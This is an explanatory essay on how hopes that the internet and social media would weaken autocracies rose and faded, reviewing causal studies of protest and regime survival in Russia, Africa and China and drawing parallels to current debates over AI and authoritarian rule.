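# What the rise and fall of liberation technology optimism implies for AI and autocracy

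## What was liberation technology, and why did the hopes rise and fall?

Liberation technology refers to digital tools, chiefly the internet, the mobile phone and social media, that help people speak, organise and hold the powerful to account. The American political scientist Larry Diamond popularised the term in *Liberation Technology* (2010). Around that time, many politicians, journalists and scholars in democracies expected these tools to weaken authoritarian governments. Ten years later, many observers believed the tools had strengthened those governments instead.

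The argument concerns autocracies, regimes whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Technology might change how much protest an autocracy faces. It might also change regime durability, meaning how long the regime survives or, put as a rate, its chance of collapsing in a given year. These are separate outcomes, since a government can face protests every month and still last for decades. Digital repression is the use of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and online manipulation against opponents.

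### Three claims in one

The optimism bundled together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others were false.

The information claim was that people with an outside source of news would learn what their rulers hid, and that a government that relied on concealment would lose support. The organising claim was that people who once needed a party, union or church to bring them together could now organise by text message. The third claim was that a modern economy runs on open networks, so a government that refused them would grow poorer, and one that admitted them would face political trouble. Writers usually call this the dictator's dilemma, but that name is also used for a different problem, which is that a feared ruler doesn't know what people really think. "Openness dilemma" is therefore clearer.

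Only the openness dilemma made the optimism general. Without it, a ruler who dreads informed and organised citizens can simply keep the technology out.

### Forecasts and hopes before 2003

Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, set out the openness dilemma in Paris in 1986 in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He pointed out that closed societies kept their photocopiers locked up, even though the science of the future would depend on access to data. Their leaders faced an "agonizing choice" between opening up and falling farther behind the West. Shultz predicted that societies that stayed closed would fall behind, but he mostly just hoped that technology would make them freer. He saw "a glimmer of hope" that it would force rulers to loosen their control, and thought China's reforms would test whether a closed society could open. He also called information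 "intrinsically neutral" and warned against underestimating its repressive uses.

Reagan himself was less careful, predicting in London in June 1989 that the David of the microchip would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. Within months, communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, a 2003 book by Kalathil and Boas on the internet under authoritarian rule, traces much of the later confidence to one interpretation of those events, that the Soviet Union fell because it could not control electronic information.

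The internet's early users added a libertarian strain. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, John Perry Barlow (1996), a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no sovereignty online. He was protesting against an American telecommunications law, and he listed China alongside Germany, France and the United States as offending governments. His one firm forecast was that the "guard posts" states were building at the borders of the network might hold "for a small time" and would then fail. He only hoped that the online world would also be more humane than the old one. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, an investigative article on dictatorships and AI, counts Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, among the optimists because he believed that digital censorship was technically impossible.

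By 2000 both American parties had taken up the idea. Kalathil and Boas record that Bill Clinton compared China's attempt to police the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall, and that in December 1999 George W. Bush asked an audience to imagine "how freedom would spread" if the internet took hold in China. The journalist Robert Wright went further, predicting that resistance to the internet's political logic would in all probability "plainly be futile within a decade or two", a period that has now passed.

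Doubts about liberation technology were about as old as the hopes for it. In *Cyberocracy Is Coming*, Ronfeldt (1992) expected the information revolution to change how states govern, but he thought new democratic, totalitarian and hybrid governments were all possible.

### Diamond, Shirky and 2011

Diamond's article is more guarded than the manifesto people often remember. It opens with the case of Sun Zhigang. Police in Guangzhou detained the 27-year-old in 2003 because he could not show a residence permit, and he died in custody after a beating. A newspaper exposed the killing, the story spread through websites and chat rooms, and within months the government announced that it would close more than 800 detention centres for migrants. But Diamond also reports that officials jailed the paper's editor, who later lost his job. A lawyer who defended the editor had his website shut down and was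 eventually arrested too.

Diamond describes how optimists and pessimists interpret these events and concludes that "both perspectives have merit". He notes that Victorians expected the telegraph to bring peace. He calls technology "merely a tool, open to both noble and nefarious purposes", and ends by saying that it is "not technology, but people, organizations, and governments that will determine who prevails." In Malaysia, the online newspaper Malaysiakini had broken the ruling coalition's hold on the news. Diamond thought a democratic breakthrough was possible there, but he expected any transition to come "mainly" from political causes.

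Diamond did make one unhedged forecast. After the Green Movement, the mass protests against Iran's disputed 2009 election, he wrote that the internet had created the awareness and the capacity to mobilise that "will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to refute.

Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, made the best case for the organising claim. *The Political Power of Social Media* (Shirky, 2011) begins in Manila in January 2001, when senators loyal to President Joseph Estrada voted to set aside evidence at his impeachment trial. Within two hours, thousands of people were converging on a main road, partly because of forwarded texts telling them where to go and to wear black. Filipinos sent close to seven million messages that week, over a million people turned out, and Estrada lost the presidency. Shirky argued that disciplined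 organisations have always had an advantage over loose crowds because they can direct their members, and that cheap messaging reduces this advantage by making it easier to act without such direction.

Shirky also described what he called shared awareness, in which each person knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. Corruption in Chinese construction was already an open secret before the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. After badly built schools collapsed on their pupils, parents circulated pictures of the damage and of their own protests. From these pictures, parents learned how many others were angry and willing to show it, which Shirky thought was what Beijing feared. Shared awareness therefore connects the claim about information with the claim about organising, because news matters most when people learn about each other from it.

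Shirky's forecasts were modest. He expected social media to strengthen civil society over "years and decades rather than weeks or months", with the slowest progress in the harshest regimes. He listed failures in Belarus, Iran and Thailand alongside the successes. Iran was probably a painful failure for him, since he had called Tehran "a key test" in Prospect's *the net advantage*. He thought falling oil prices and expensive wheat had weakened the Soviet state, and that communication helped organised citizens take power once it was weak. He did not credit broadcasts or photocopiers with ending the Cold War.

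Then crowds drove out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, and much of this caution disappeared from public discussion. The blurb for *Liberation Technology*, a Journal of Democracy collection that Diamond co-edited, refers to Egypt's "Facebook revolution", though it also cites China and Iran as counterexamples. In *Realism, Idealism and Social Media*, written that March, Shirky (2011) still predicted that most autocracies would survive the wave. He could not yet tell whether the new tools would resemble the printing press, which permanently changed politics, or terrestrial television, which governments brought under control. He wrote in the discussion below the piece that the count of autocracies would end up at "Status Quo Minus Two" if television was the right comparison.

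### The early doubts, and what counts as evidence

Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas had been arguing against the consensus for a decade by then. *The Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas 2001) compared China with Cuba. Cuba rationed access, while China promoted it and relied on filtering, monitoring, selective arrests and the self-censorship that these encourage. Optimists had largely overlooked that both governments also built the kind of internet they wanted from the start, with state-run networks, official propaganda and online public services that might make citizens more content. Kalathil and Boas predicted that such control could last through "the short to medium term" and called the long run an open question.

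Their 2003 book extended the comparison to eight countries and reached a similar verdict. Kalathil and Boas acknowledge a weakness in their selection, which covered only regimes that were still standing and left out Indonesia, where students had used e-mail to coordinate protests before Suharto fell in 1998. Such a sample can show how control works but not how often it fails. Egypt stood out to them among the eight because it put no real restrictions on the internet. Its president was among the rulers who fell in 2011, though a single case proves little.

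Statistical studies did not settle the matter either. Christopher Kedzie compared 144 countries and found that those with better access to e-mail networks were more democratic. Pippa Norris found a similar link between internet use and democracy in 179 countries, but it vanished once she allowed for economic development, since rich countries tend to have both. She also suspected that democracy encouraged the spread of the internet, rather than the reverse. Later work was no more consistent. Meier's *Do “Liberation Technologies” Change the Balance of Power Between Repressive Regimes* reviews two studies by Jacob Groshek, both covering 1994 to 2003, before Facebook existed. One found that the spread of the internet was associated with more democracy. The other used each country's earlier history to forecast its democracy score. Only 3 of 72 countries did better than forecast, and there was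 no sign that the internet was the reason.

All of these are correlations, so they don't show which thing causes the other, or whether something else causes both. A natural experiment gives better evidence of cause by using an accident of history, geography or weather that gave a technology to some people and not to others, almost at random. If hills block a signal from reaching some towns, and the towns were otherwise alike, then a later difference in their politics probably comes from the signal. The researcher still has to show that the towns were alike, which is the claim critics most often dispute.

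East German television is evidence against the information claim. Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, discussed it at a public event on his book *The Net Delusion* (Morozov and Myers, 2011). Western broadcasts reached about 80 percent of East German territory. According to Morozov, people outside their reach were more politically active and applied for the most exit visas, while those inside it mostly watched American soap operas. Entertainment may have made life under the regime easier to bear. But viewers cannot use television to call a meeting, so it is not evidence against the organising claim.

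### The turn

Morozov had been an optimist himself. He spent about three years training bloggers and activists across the former Soviet Union, and he was among the first to call the April 2009 protests in Moldova a "Twitter revolution". According to Detector Media's *Evgeny Morozov* (2011), it later emerged that Moldova had few Twitter users and that ordinary telephones had mattered as much. His doubts grew when state-owned news agencies in Iran published protesters' own photographs with unidentified faces circled in red and asked readers to name them.

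Morozov's most original forecast was that governments would censor person by person, using what people reveal about themselves online. The openness dilemma rests on the assumption that a government must censor everyone or no one. But if a banker whose friends are bankers and who reads the financial press could use the whole internet, while a human rights activist could reach only a few approved sites, the economy need not suffer. In *Whither Internet Control?*, Morozov (2011) also warned people who built tools for evading censorship that a government unable to block blogs could still jail the people who write them. He expected more pressure on companies to police their users, more domestic substitutes for American platforms, and video surveillance that computers could search.

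Yet Morozov did not think dictators were bound to win, as Zuckerman (2011) records in *morozov vs tufekci at the us naval academy*, notes on a debate that spring. Slee (2011), in *Internet-Centrism 1 (of 3)*, quotes the book's stated premise that the West must give up its illusions in order "to salvage the Internet's promise". Morozov's evidence had the same limit as the optimists' evidence. It showed that regimes used the new tools, sometimes cleverly, but not that the regimes lasted longer as a result.

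The journalist Malcolm Gladwell separately attacked the organising claim. *Small Change* (Gladwell, 2010) opens with four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. Friends who trusted one another could face that kind of danger together, but online networks consist mostly of acquaintances, or weak ties. Gladwell grants that weak ties are excellent for spreading ideas, but concludes that they "seldom lead to high-risk activism". He kept this view when Egyptians filled the streets a few months later. Chander (2012), in *Jasmine Revolutions*, quotes his reply that people with a grievance "will always find ways to communicate with each other".

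That answer is a partial concession. Even if people always find a way, an easier way might bring out more of them, and Gladwell's historical example cannot settle whether it does. Shirky had also pointed out, in Prospect, that insurrections begin with a small, young and educated minority. Weak ties might bring in others after that minority has taken the first risks.

Two later developments completed the change of mood. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk and obtained data from large American internet companies. The documents showed that surveillance on an enormous scale was feasible, and they damaged the idea of the United States as guardian of a free internet. They are not evidence about how long autocracies last, because they concerned a democracy.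 The second development was a change in Diamond's emphasis. In 2010 he had described digital repression as one side of a race, but by January 2019 it was his main subject, and he was writing in the Journal of Democracy, under the heading "The Road to Digital Unfreedom", about a threat of "postmodern totalitarianism".

### The same quarrel about AI

Expectations about artificial intelligence are now divided in much the same way as earlier expectations about liberation technology. People who expect AI to favour freedom revive all three of the earlier claims. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read, write and answer questions, could tell a citizen what the newspapers omit. Anyone can download some of these models and run them without the maker's permission, which makes them hard to withdraw. A small opposition group could do as much research, translation and planning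 as a much larger one. And a government that kept capable AI out, or weakened it to keep it obedient, would lose economic growth.

Those who expect AI to favour autocrats point first to the labour it saves. Censorship, espionage and propaganda used to require many people. The Insider reports that Chinese systems now catch the sarcasm, puns and doctored images that once required human moderators, and expects language models to help the authorities detect discontent and suppress protests before they start. The same article describes less progress in Russia, where only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI by May 2026, and a contractor failed to deliver the protest-forecasting system that the security service had ordered.

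## Did mobile phones and social media cause more protest?

Mobile phones and social media brought more people out to protest in several countries, mostly when people were already angry for other reasons. Within autocracies, however, cities with more internet access seem to have had fewer protests, though this pattern held only until a protest began. How people decide whether to join a protest helps explain both findings.

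Protest is a collective action problem. If protesters win cheaper bread or a fair election, everybody benefits, including those who stayed at home, but only the protesters risk a beating or arrest. Each person therefore has a reason to leave protesting to others, and even a government that nearly everyone dislikes may face no protests. The risk to each protester also falls as turnout rises, since police can arrest ten people more easily than ten thousand, so people watch what others do before deciding whether to join.

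### Thresholds, and what a phone changes

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives a simple model of how people decide whether to join a group action such as a protest. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others they must see join before the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 99 in a group of 100 will join only after everyone else has.

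Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

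The same rule works for any mix of thresholds. Write F(x) for the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) for the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. If 60 percent have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined at the next step. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

Eagerness alone is therefore a poor predictor of protest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models Revised* that a group whose members badly want to act can be stuck waiting for someone to throw the first rock, while the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, which is less eager on average, mobilises completely. They also found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps in thresholds, so real crowds are probably less fragile than the one in Granovetter's example.

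Whether someone's threshold is met depends on how many protesters they can see, and a phone can change that number. If the original 100 people are spread over ten streets, ten to a street, with no view from one street to the next, nobody can see more than nine others. At most ten people then join, and only if the ten boldest all live on the same street. If everyone has a phone that shows all ten streets, all 100 join again.

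Phones can also connect crowds that would have stalled separately. Suppose two cities each have a copy of the crowd that produced a single rioter. If people in each city can see what happens in the other, they see two rioters. The four people with threshold 2 then join, and the rest follow until all 200 are rioting. This only works if people respond to the number of rioters rather than the share, and a distant crowd gives less protection from the local police than one in the same square. Phones may also show people that the crowd is small, or that soldiers are shooting.

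News can instead change the thresholds themselves. Someone who learns that an official stole the school budget may become willing to march with fewer companions. This example illustrates the information claim from the first wave of optimism, while the streets and cities above illustrate the organising claim. The model assumes that people become more willing to join as others do, so it leaves out the possibility that some stay at home because they expect plenty of others to go.

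### Protest in places with better connections

Many African countries had almost no landlines before mobile networks arrived, which makes the continent a good place to look for an effect of phones on protest. In *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined detailed maps of mobile coverage from 1998 to 2012 with the locations of protests in news reports. Simply comparing areas by coverage would mislead, because cities may get coverage early and have more protests anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning as an instrument, a source of differences in phone adoption that has little to do with politics. Storms damage mobile equipment, and areas with more lightning adopted phones more slowly. Lightning showed no relationship with protest before these areas had mobile phones, which supports the idea that it affected protest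 only through the phones.

Mobile coverage increased protest only in bad economic times. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the protest data used.

A downturn gives people a grievance and a reason to blame the government, and those without work lose no wages by protesting. In Granovetter's terms, hard times lower people's thresholds for joining, and phones then help them see or hear that others are protesting. When few people have a reason to start, phones mostly show them that others are staying home.

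The effect was larger in cities, in areas with a history of conflict, in countries that were not democracies, and where the state controlled the traditional media. Surveys of Africans about their own participation in protests gave very similar results, so phones helping journalists hear about protests that would have happened anyway can't fully explain the effect. A more serious limitation is that the study largely predates mobile internet in Africa. The phones were mostly for calls and texts, so the results provide little evidence about social media.

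Russia provides the best evidence on social media. In December 2011, fraud in a parliamentary election set off an unexpected wave of demonstrations. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examined whether VKontakte (VK), the country's dominant social network, contributed to the protests. The study covered 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote.

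Their natural experiment relied on how VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students to join through a university forum and approved each account personally. The first users told friends and relatives in their home towns, who told others, and towns that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years still had more VK users in 2011. Enikolopov and colleagues compared these towns with others, adjusting for how many students each had sent several years earlier or later. The adjustment matters because a town that always sends many students to a leading university is probably unusual in other ways too.

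Where VK had 10 percent more users, the probability of a protest was 4.6 percentage points higher and the number of protesters was 19 percent higher. About 21 percent of the cities had a protest, so this is a large effect for a modest difference in users. VK's reach in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested at the end of the Soviet period, in the labour unrest of 1997 to 2002 or in 2005, nor how they had voted before VK existed. The researchers also repeated the first step, predicting VK's spread from student cohorts, with more than 60 other Russian universities. Durov's cohort at his own university was an unusually good predictor, as it should be if the story about VK's origins is right.

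It is hard to think of a rival explanation that fits all of this. But the result comes from one weekend in one country, and from a protest with an obvious trigger.

### Did people learn about the government or about each other?

More people protested in cities with more VK users, even though people in these cities were somewhat happier with the government. These cities gave the government's side more votes in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In a survey a few weeks before the 2011 election, their residents were also more favourable to the ruling party and less likely to say that they would protest. Public posts on VK were, on average, not hostile to the regime. This suggests that VK did not increase protest by spreading bad news about the government.

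Enikolopov and colleagues ran three further tests of whether coordination was the reason. The tests were indirect, but the results of all three were consistent with it. Their model implied that VK's effect on protest should grow with city size if VK helped people coordinate, but not if it only spread news. The effect did grow with city size. The second test compared cities by how evenly their users were split between VK and Facebook. Users of both networks could read about the fraud, but somebody on VK could not easily organise with somebody on Facebook. Cities with a more even split had fewer protests, although this result was statistically clear only in larger cities. In the third test, VK had an effect only where its share of the population passed a critical level, as one would expect if people need to see enough others before they join a protest.

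In Africa, by contrast, Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half the effect of phones on protest to information and half to coordination. Information may have mattered more there than in Russia because people had more to learn. The effect was strongest where the state had captured the media, whereas Russians on both networks were already discussing the stolen election.

Better evidence on the information claim comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As 3G arrived in a region, approval of the government fell. People also became less confident in the courts and the honesty of elections, and more likely to think the government was corrupt. According to a summary of the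 study, *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021), a decade of 3G expansion reduced approval as much as a 2.2 percentage point rise in unemployment.

People appear to have been learning about real corruption. Where 3G was available, actual corruption scandals did more to convince people that their government was corrupt. One such scandal was the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of records about offshore companies. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G instead improved people's opinion of their government.

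Approval of the government fell only where the internet was uncensored, and it fell most where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. This suggests that online censorship worked, at least for protecting a government's reputation.

This may be consistent with the Russian finding, because 3G gave people access to the whole web, while VK was a single network whose posts did not lean against the government. But Guriev and colleagues measured opinion, and lower approval of a government does not necessarily lead to protest. It also does not always favour liberal politics. As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes to anti-establishment populist parties, while other opposition parties gained none.

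A free newspaper could also supply the missing information, but its readers, like East Germans watching Western television, could not use it to organise. In this respect, a language model that privately answers one person's questions is more like a newspaper than VK.

### Spread from city to city

The Russian and African studies compare places with and without a technology. In China, researchers could also follow how one protest set off another. Weibo, a microblogging service similar to Twitter, opened in August 2009 and had over 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion posts to measure how closely Weibo connected each pair of cities. They counted how often people in one city reposted messages from the other, leaving out messages about protests and strikes, and compared these links with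 the timing of thousands of protests and strikes between 2006 and 2017. The protest records came from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington, because official sources publish no such data.

Two cities with strong ties on Weibo probably also have similar industries and many phone calls between them, so unrest might spread from one to the other even without Weibo. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how events had spread between the same cities before Weibo existed and removed that pattern from their estimates.

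Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of protests elsewhere within two days by 34 percent of its average level. For strikes the figure was 21 percent. The effect was strongest between events of the same kind, such as strikes in the same industry. But events also spread across causes, for example from protests about corruption to protests about pollution. Each event had only a small effect on any one other cause, but there were so many other causes that the total effect on them was larger than the effect within the same cause.

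Weibo had an even bigger effect on the largest waves of protest. Just before it opened, the largest weekly wave reached cities with about 4 percent of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 this share would have risen to 6 percent without Weibo, and that it rose to nearly 15 percent with Weibo. They estimate a one in twenty chance of a wave reaching cities with at least 22 percent of the population. These figures count all residents of the affected cities, most of whom were not protesting. Still, the Chinese government tolerates many small local protests and worries mainly about them joining up, so it probably cared most about the size of the waves.

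Censorship had removed most of what would help an organiser, so few posts said where and when to meet. Most of the roughly four million posts about protests and strikes described their causes and expressed anger or sympathy. Protest spread anyway. Perhaps people took news of a protest elsewhere as a sign that the authorities were allowing protests for the moment, or thought that officials would find it harder to punish many cities at once. Or they may just have been angry. The study can't separate these explanations, but the first two fit the example of two stalled crowds that come into view of each other.

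This counts against Gladwell's view that the weak ties of online networks seldom lead to risky action, because people reposting messages from a distant city are presumably not all close friends. But a small local protest in China is often less dangerous than a sit-in was in Greensboro, though organisers can still lose their jobs or go to prison. The posts also date from 2009 to 2013, before Chinese controls on the internet became much stricter.

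### Fewer protests that start, more that continue

Weidmann and Rød's *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019) seems to contradict all this. It covers a wider set of autocracies and finds that protests against the regime were less likely in cities with more internet access. For the study, they built a database of the exact dates and places of protests, which held 19,329 events in 76 countries by the time of a review by Pickering.

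Once a protest had begun, the relationship reversed. Protests in well-connected cities were more likely to continue and to inspire protests elsewhere in the country, especially in the first days. Pickering compares the internet to fuel for a fire that grievances have already lit. Internet access helped a protest continue only if the authorities had not violently repressed the previous one, although Weidmann and Rød found no sign that repression stopped protest from spreading to other cities.

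They explain the reversal by who controls the internet and how quickly that control takes effect. Governments decide when and where to build networks. Over several years they can use those networks to censor, watch critics and run services better, which should reduce the number of protests that start. But once people are in the street and sending pictures, a government may have only hours to react. The reduction in protest was clearest in autocracies that had partly liberalised, for example by letting citizens form organisations. Rulers there may have been using the internet to recover control they had given up in other areas.

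Granovetter's model allows for both effects. A government that finds and jails its boldest critics removes the people with thresholds of 0 and 1, so in an ordinary month no protest starts. (Whether digital surveillance, such as facial recognition, achieves this needs separate evidence.) A stolen election or a jump in prices then lowers thresholds across the whole population at once. People the authorities have never heard of become willing to start a protest, and everybody else can see them on a phone.

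Findings from Russia, Africa and China also suggest that a network's effect depends heavily on whether something has gone wrong. Russians in cities with many VK users were less ready to protest before the 2011 election and protested more after it. In Africa, mobile phones made no difference to protest in good years. In China, Weibo made protest waves larger on average and more varied in size.

Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. Weidmann and Rød did not have a natural experiment, and governments may build networks first in cities that were unlikely to protest anyway. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (Kuznetsova and Tolbert, 2023) contrasts Weidmann and Rød's work, which covered 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012, with a study by Ruijgrok of more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013. Ruijgrok found that higher internet use went with more protests in autocracies. Weidmann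 and Rød counted the internet addresses in a city, which measures equipment, while Ruijgrok used the share of people who go online. That difference alone might explain the different results.

Kuznetsova and Tolbert suspected that the period mattered too. They followed 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. In countries that were not democracies, they found that growing internet use went with more protests through 2010, but they detected no link from 2011 on. They conclude that rulers learned to control the technology. That is plausible, but their test gives it little support, because the link between internet access and protest was much the same in heavily and lightly censored countries. They suggest that propaganda and distraction, rather than censorship, weakened the link, but they did not test this. Mobile subscriptions also still went with slightly more protest in autocracies after 2010. And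 timing can't explain why Weidmann and Rød found fewer protests in years when Kuznetsova and Tolbert found more.

### How much of the research shows cause

The studies described so far are among the best in a large literature that is mostly weaker. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics published up to September 2021. It classifies 354 associations between digital media and the ten most common political outcomes as good or bad for democracy.

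Political participation mostly rose with the use of digital media. Political knowledge usually rose too, but with more exceptions, partly because people who expect news to find them on social media may stop looking for it. In the reviewed studies, these gains appeared most often in autocracies and new democracies. Trust in institutions fell almost everywhere. Polarisation and support for populists tended to rise, more so in established democracies.

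"Participation" here ranges from sharing a political post to marching in a dictatorship. Falling trust is also ambiguous. It may be a warning sign in a democracy, but a citizen who stops trusting a corrupt autocrat may just be better informed. The reviewers therefore declined to label such results good or bad under authoritarian regimes. They cite a study which found that internet exposure reduced support for the government in Malaysia, where Diamond had hoped for a breakthrough.

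Only 24 of the 496 articles, about 5 percent, offered causal evidence on these outcomes. Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that only two of the 24 dealt with participation in protest, and they knew of two more elsewhere. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no causal study of participation in the autocracies of Africa or the Middle East, so their review contains no causal estimate of Facebook's effect on the Arab uprisings of 2011. They counted only media that use the internet, which may be why the African study of calls and texts is missing.

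The favourable findings may also be somewhat inflated. Among outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, studies that did not share their data reported 103 favourable associations and 33 unfavourable ones, while those that did reported 19 and 14. The reviewers think this difference may reflect the many surveys about participation, which often don't publish data, but it is still a reason for caution. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations.

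In 2025 Ziqian Xia, Jinquan Ye and Ramit Debnath repeated the review and extended it to March 2024. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, they added 110 articles, found a few small coding errors, and reached the same main conclusions. This supports the original count but does little to establish cause, because most of the newer evidence is also correlational. Lisa Oswald, who led the original review with Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, said "What causes what?" was still the most urgent question.

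## Did more protest bring down more autocracies?

More protest probably did not bring down more autocracies. Mass movements against governments became much more common after 2000, but protests toppled autocracies about as often as they had in the second half of the twentieth century. It is still unclear whether the internet, or a government's control over it, changes how long an autocracy lasts. Few autocracies collapse in any decade, so researchers have little to compare.

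### How autocrats lose power

Dictators have lost power to regime insiders far more often than to popular uprisings. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a constitutional route such as an election or hereditary succession. Among the 303 leaders whose cause of removal was clear, insiders (members of the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security forces) removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

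These figures are about leaders, and a regime can outlast its leader. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and communist rule in the Soviet Union went on for another 27 years. The roles of crowds and insiders are also hard to separate, because a crowd can matter partly through its effect on soldiers, as it did in Romania. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was a prisoner.

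The usual source on the fall of regimes, rather than leaders, is a dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), which records when and how autocratic regimes ended in countries with more than a million people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) extended it to 2017. Between 1946 and 2000, 198 regimes fell, about a third of them to coups and 16 percent to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, coups brought down 9 percent of the regimes that fell, and protests 23 percent. Protests were now level with elections as the most common way for an autocracy to end, and many of those elections took place amid mass protests. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* concludes that protest has become the main threat to dictators.

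That is fair as a statement about shares, but protest brought down roughly 0.6 autocracies a year in both periods. Sixteen percent of 198 is about 32 regimes in 55 years. Only about 41 regimes fell between 2001 and 2017, so 23 percent is nine or ten regimes in 17 years. The number of autocracies did not change enough to alter the comparison much. Protest's share grew mainly because coups became much rarer. Including the elections that protesters forced would raise the recent figure, though it might raise the older one too.

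### Did autocracies with more internet become more democratic?

Before their work on protest in cities, Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied the internet's effect on whole regimes. They first asked which autocracies let the internet in. If the internet frees people, the rulers who worry most about public opinion should be the slowest to build it.

They found the opposite when they compared each of about 80 autocracies with itself over time, using data from 1993 to 2010. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, scores press censorship from 0 to 100. When a country's score rose by ten points, the share of people online was about 0.3 percentage points higher one to three years later, after adjusting for income, growth, trade, civil war and other differences. On average only about 5 percent of people in these countries were online,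 so the increase was about 6 percent of the average level. Wider internet use did not predict more censorship later, so it does not seem to have caused the censorship.

Their example is Saudi Arabia, where the monarchy delayed public access until its filters were ready and then sent all foreign traffic through a single gateway. By 2010, the world's remaining monarchies had on average 45 percent of their people online. Rød and Weidmann take this as a sign that rulers expected the internet to help them watch and persuade their citizens. Another possibility is that these rulers wanted the economic benefits and were confident they could contain the risk. In either case, the risk did not deter the governments that censored most from adopting the internet.

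In the second part of the study, Rød and Weidmann tested whether autocracies with more internet use were more likely to democratise. They measured democratisation both as any move towards democracy on a standard index of political institutions and as a complete transition to democracy. Neither the share of people online nor its yearly growth had a detectable effect on either measure.

They then looked more closely at 2006 to 2010, when social media was spreading. Autocracies with below-median internet use made 11 moves towards democracy and none away from it. Those with above-median use made seven moves towards democracy and eight away. These counts seem to be evidence against liberation technology, but they don't control for wealth or anything else. Some of the moves were also slight. Myanmar in 2008 and Sudan in 2010 count as moves towards democracy, although the same regimes still ruled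 both countries years later.

Rød and Weidmann describe their results as moderate support for the view that the internet is a technology of repression. That support comes from their findings on which autocracies expanded the internet. When they tested its effect on democratic change, they found none in either direction. Rød acknowledged in a summary for the political science site Good Authority that the internet's expansion did not seem to reduce the possibility of democratic change either. Their data end in 2010, just before the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt.

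### Does digital repression keep regimes in power?

The number of people online is a crude measure, because a country with a free internet and one with a filtered internet can have the same number of people online. Frantz and colleagues instead built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six government practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled social media. They compared the index with protest, violence and regime collapse in autocracies from 2001 to 2017.

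Digital repression was associated with less protest. A one-unit increase on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year, usually 58 percent, by 4 to 6 percentage points. The same increase was associated with roughly 6 to 10 percent less protest on a measure based on the number of events. These estimates come from changes within each regime, so lasting differences between, say, Cuba and Jordan cannot explain them.

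Cambodia illustrates the pattern and why it is hard to interpret. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the web and took more control of the telecommunications industry. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so we can't tell from this case which of these worked.

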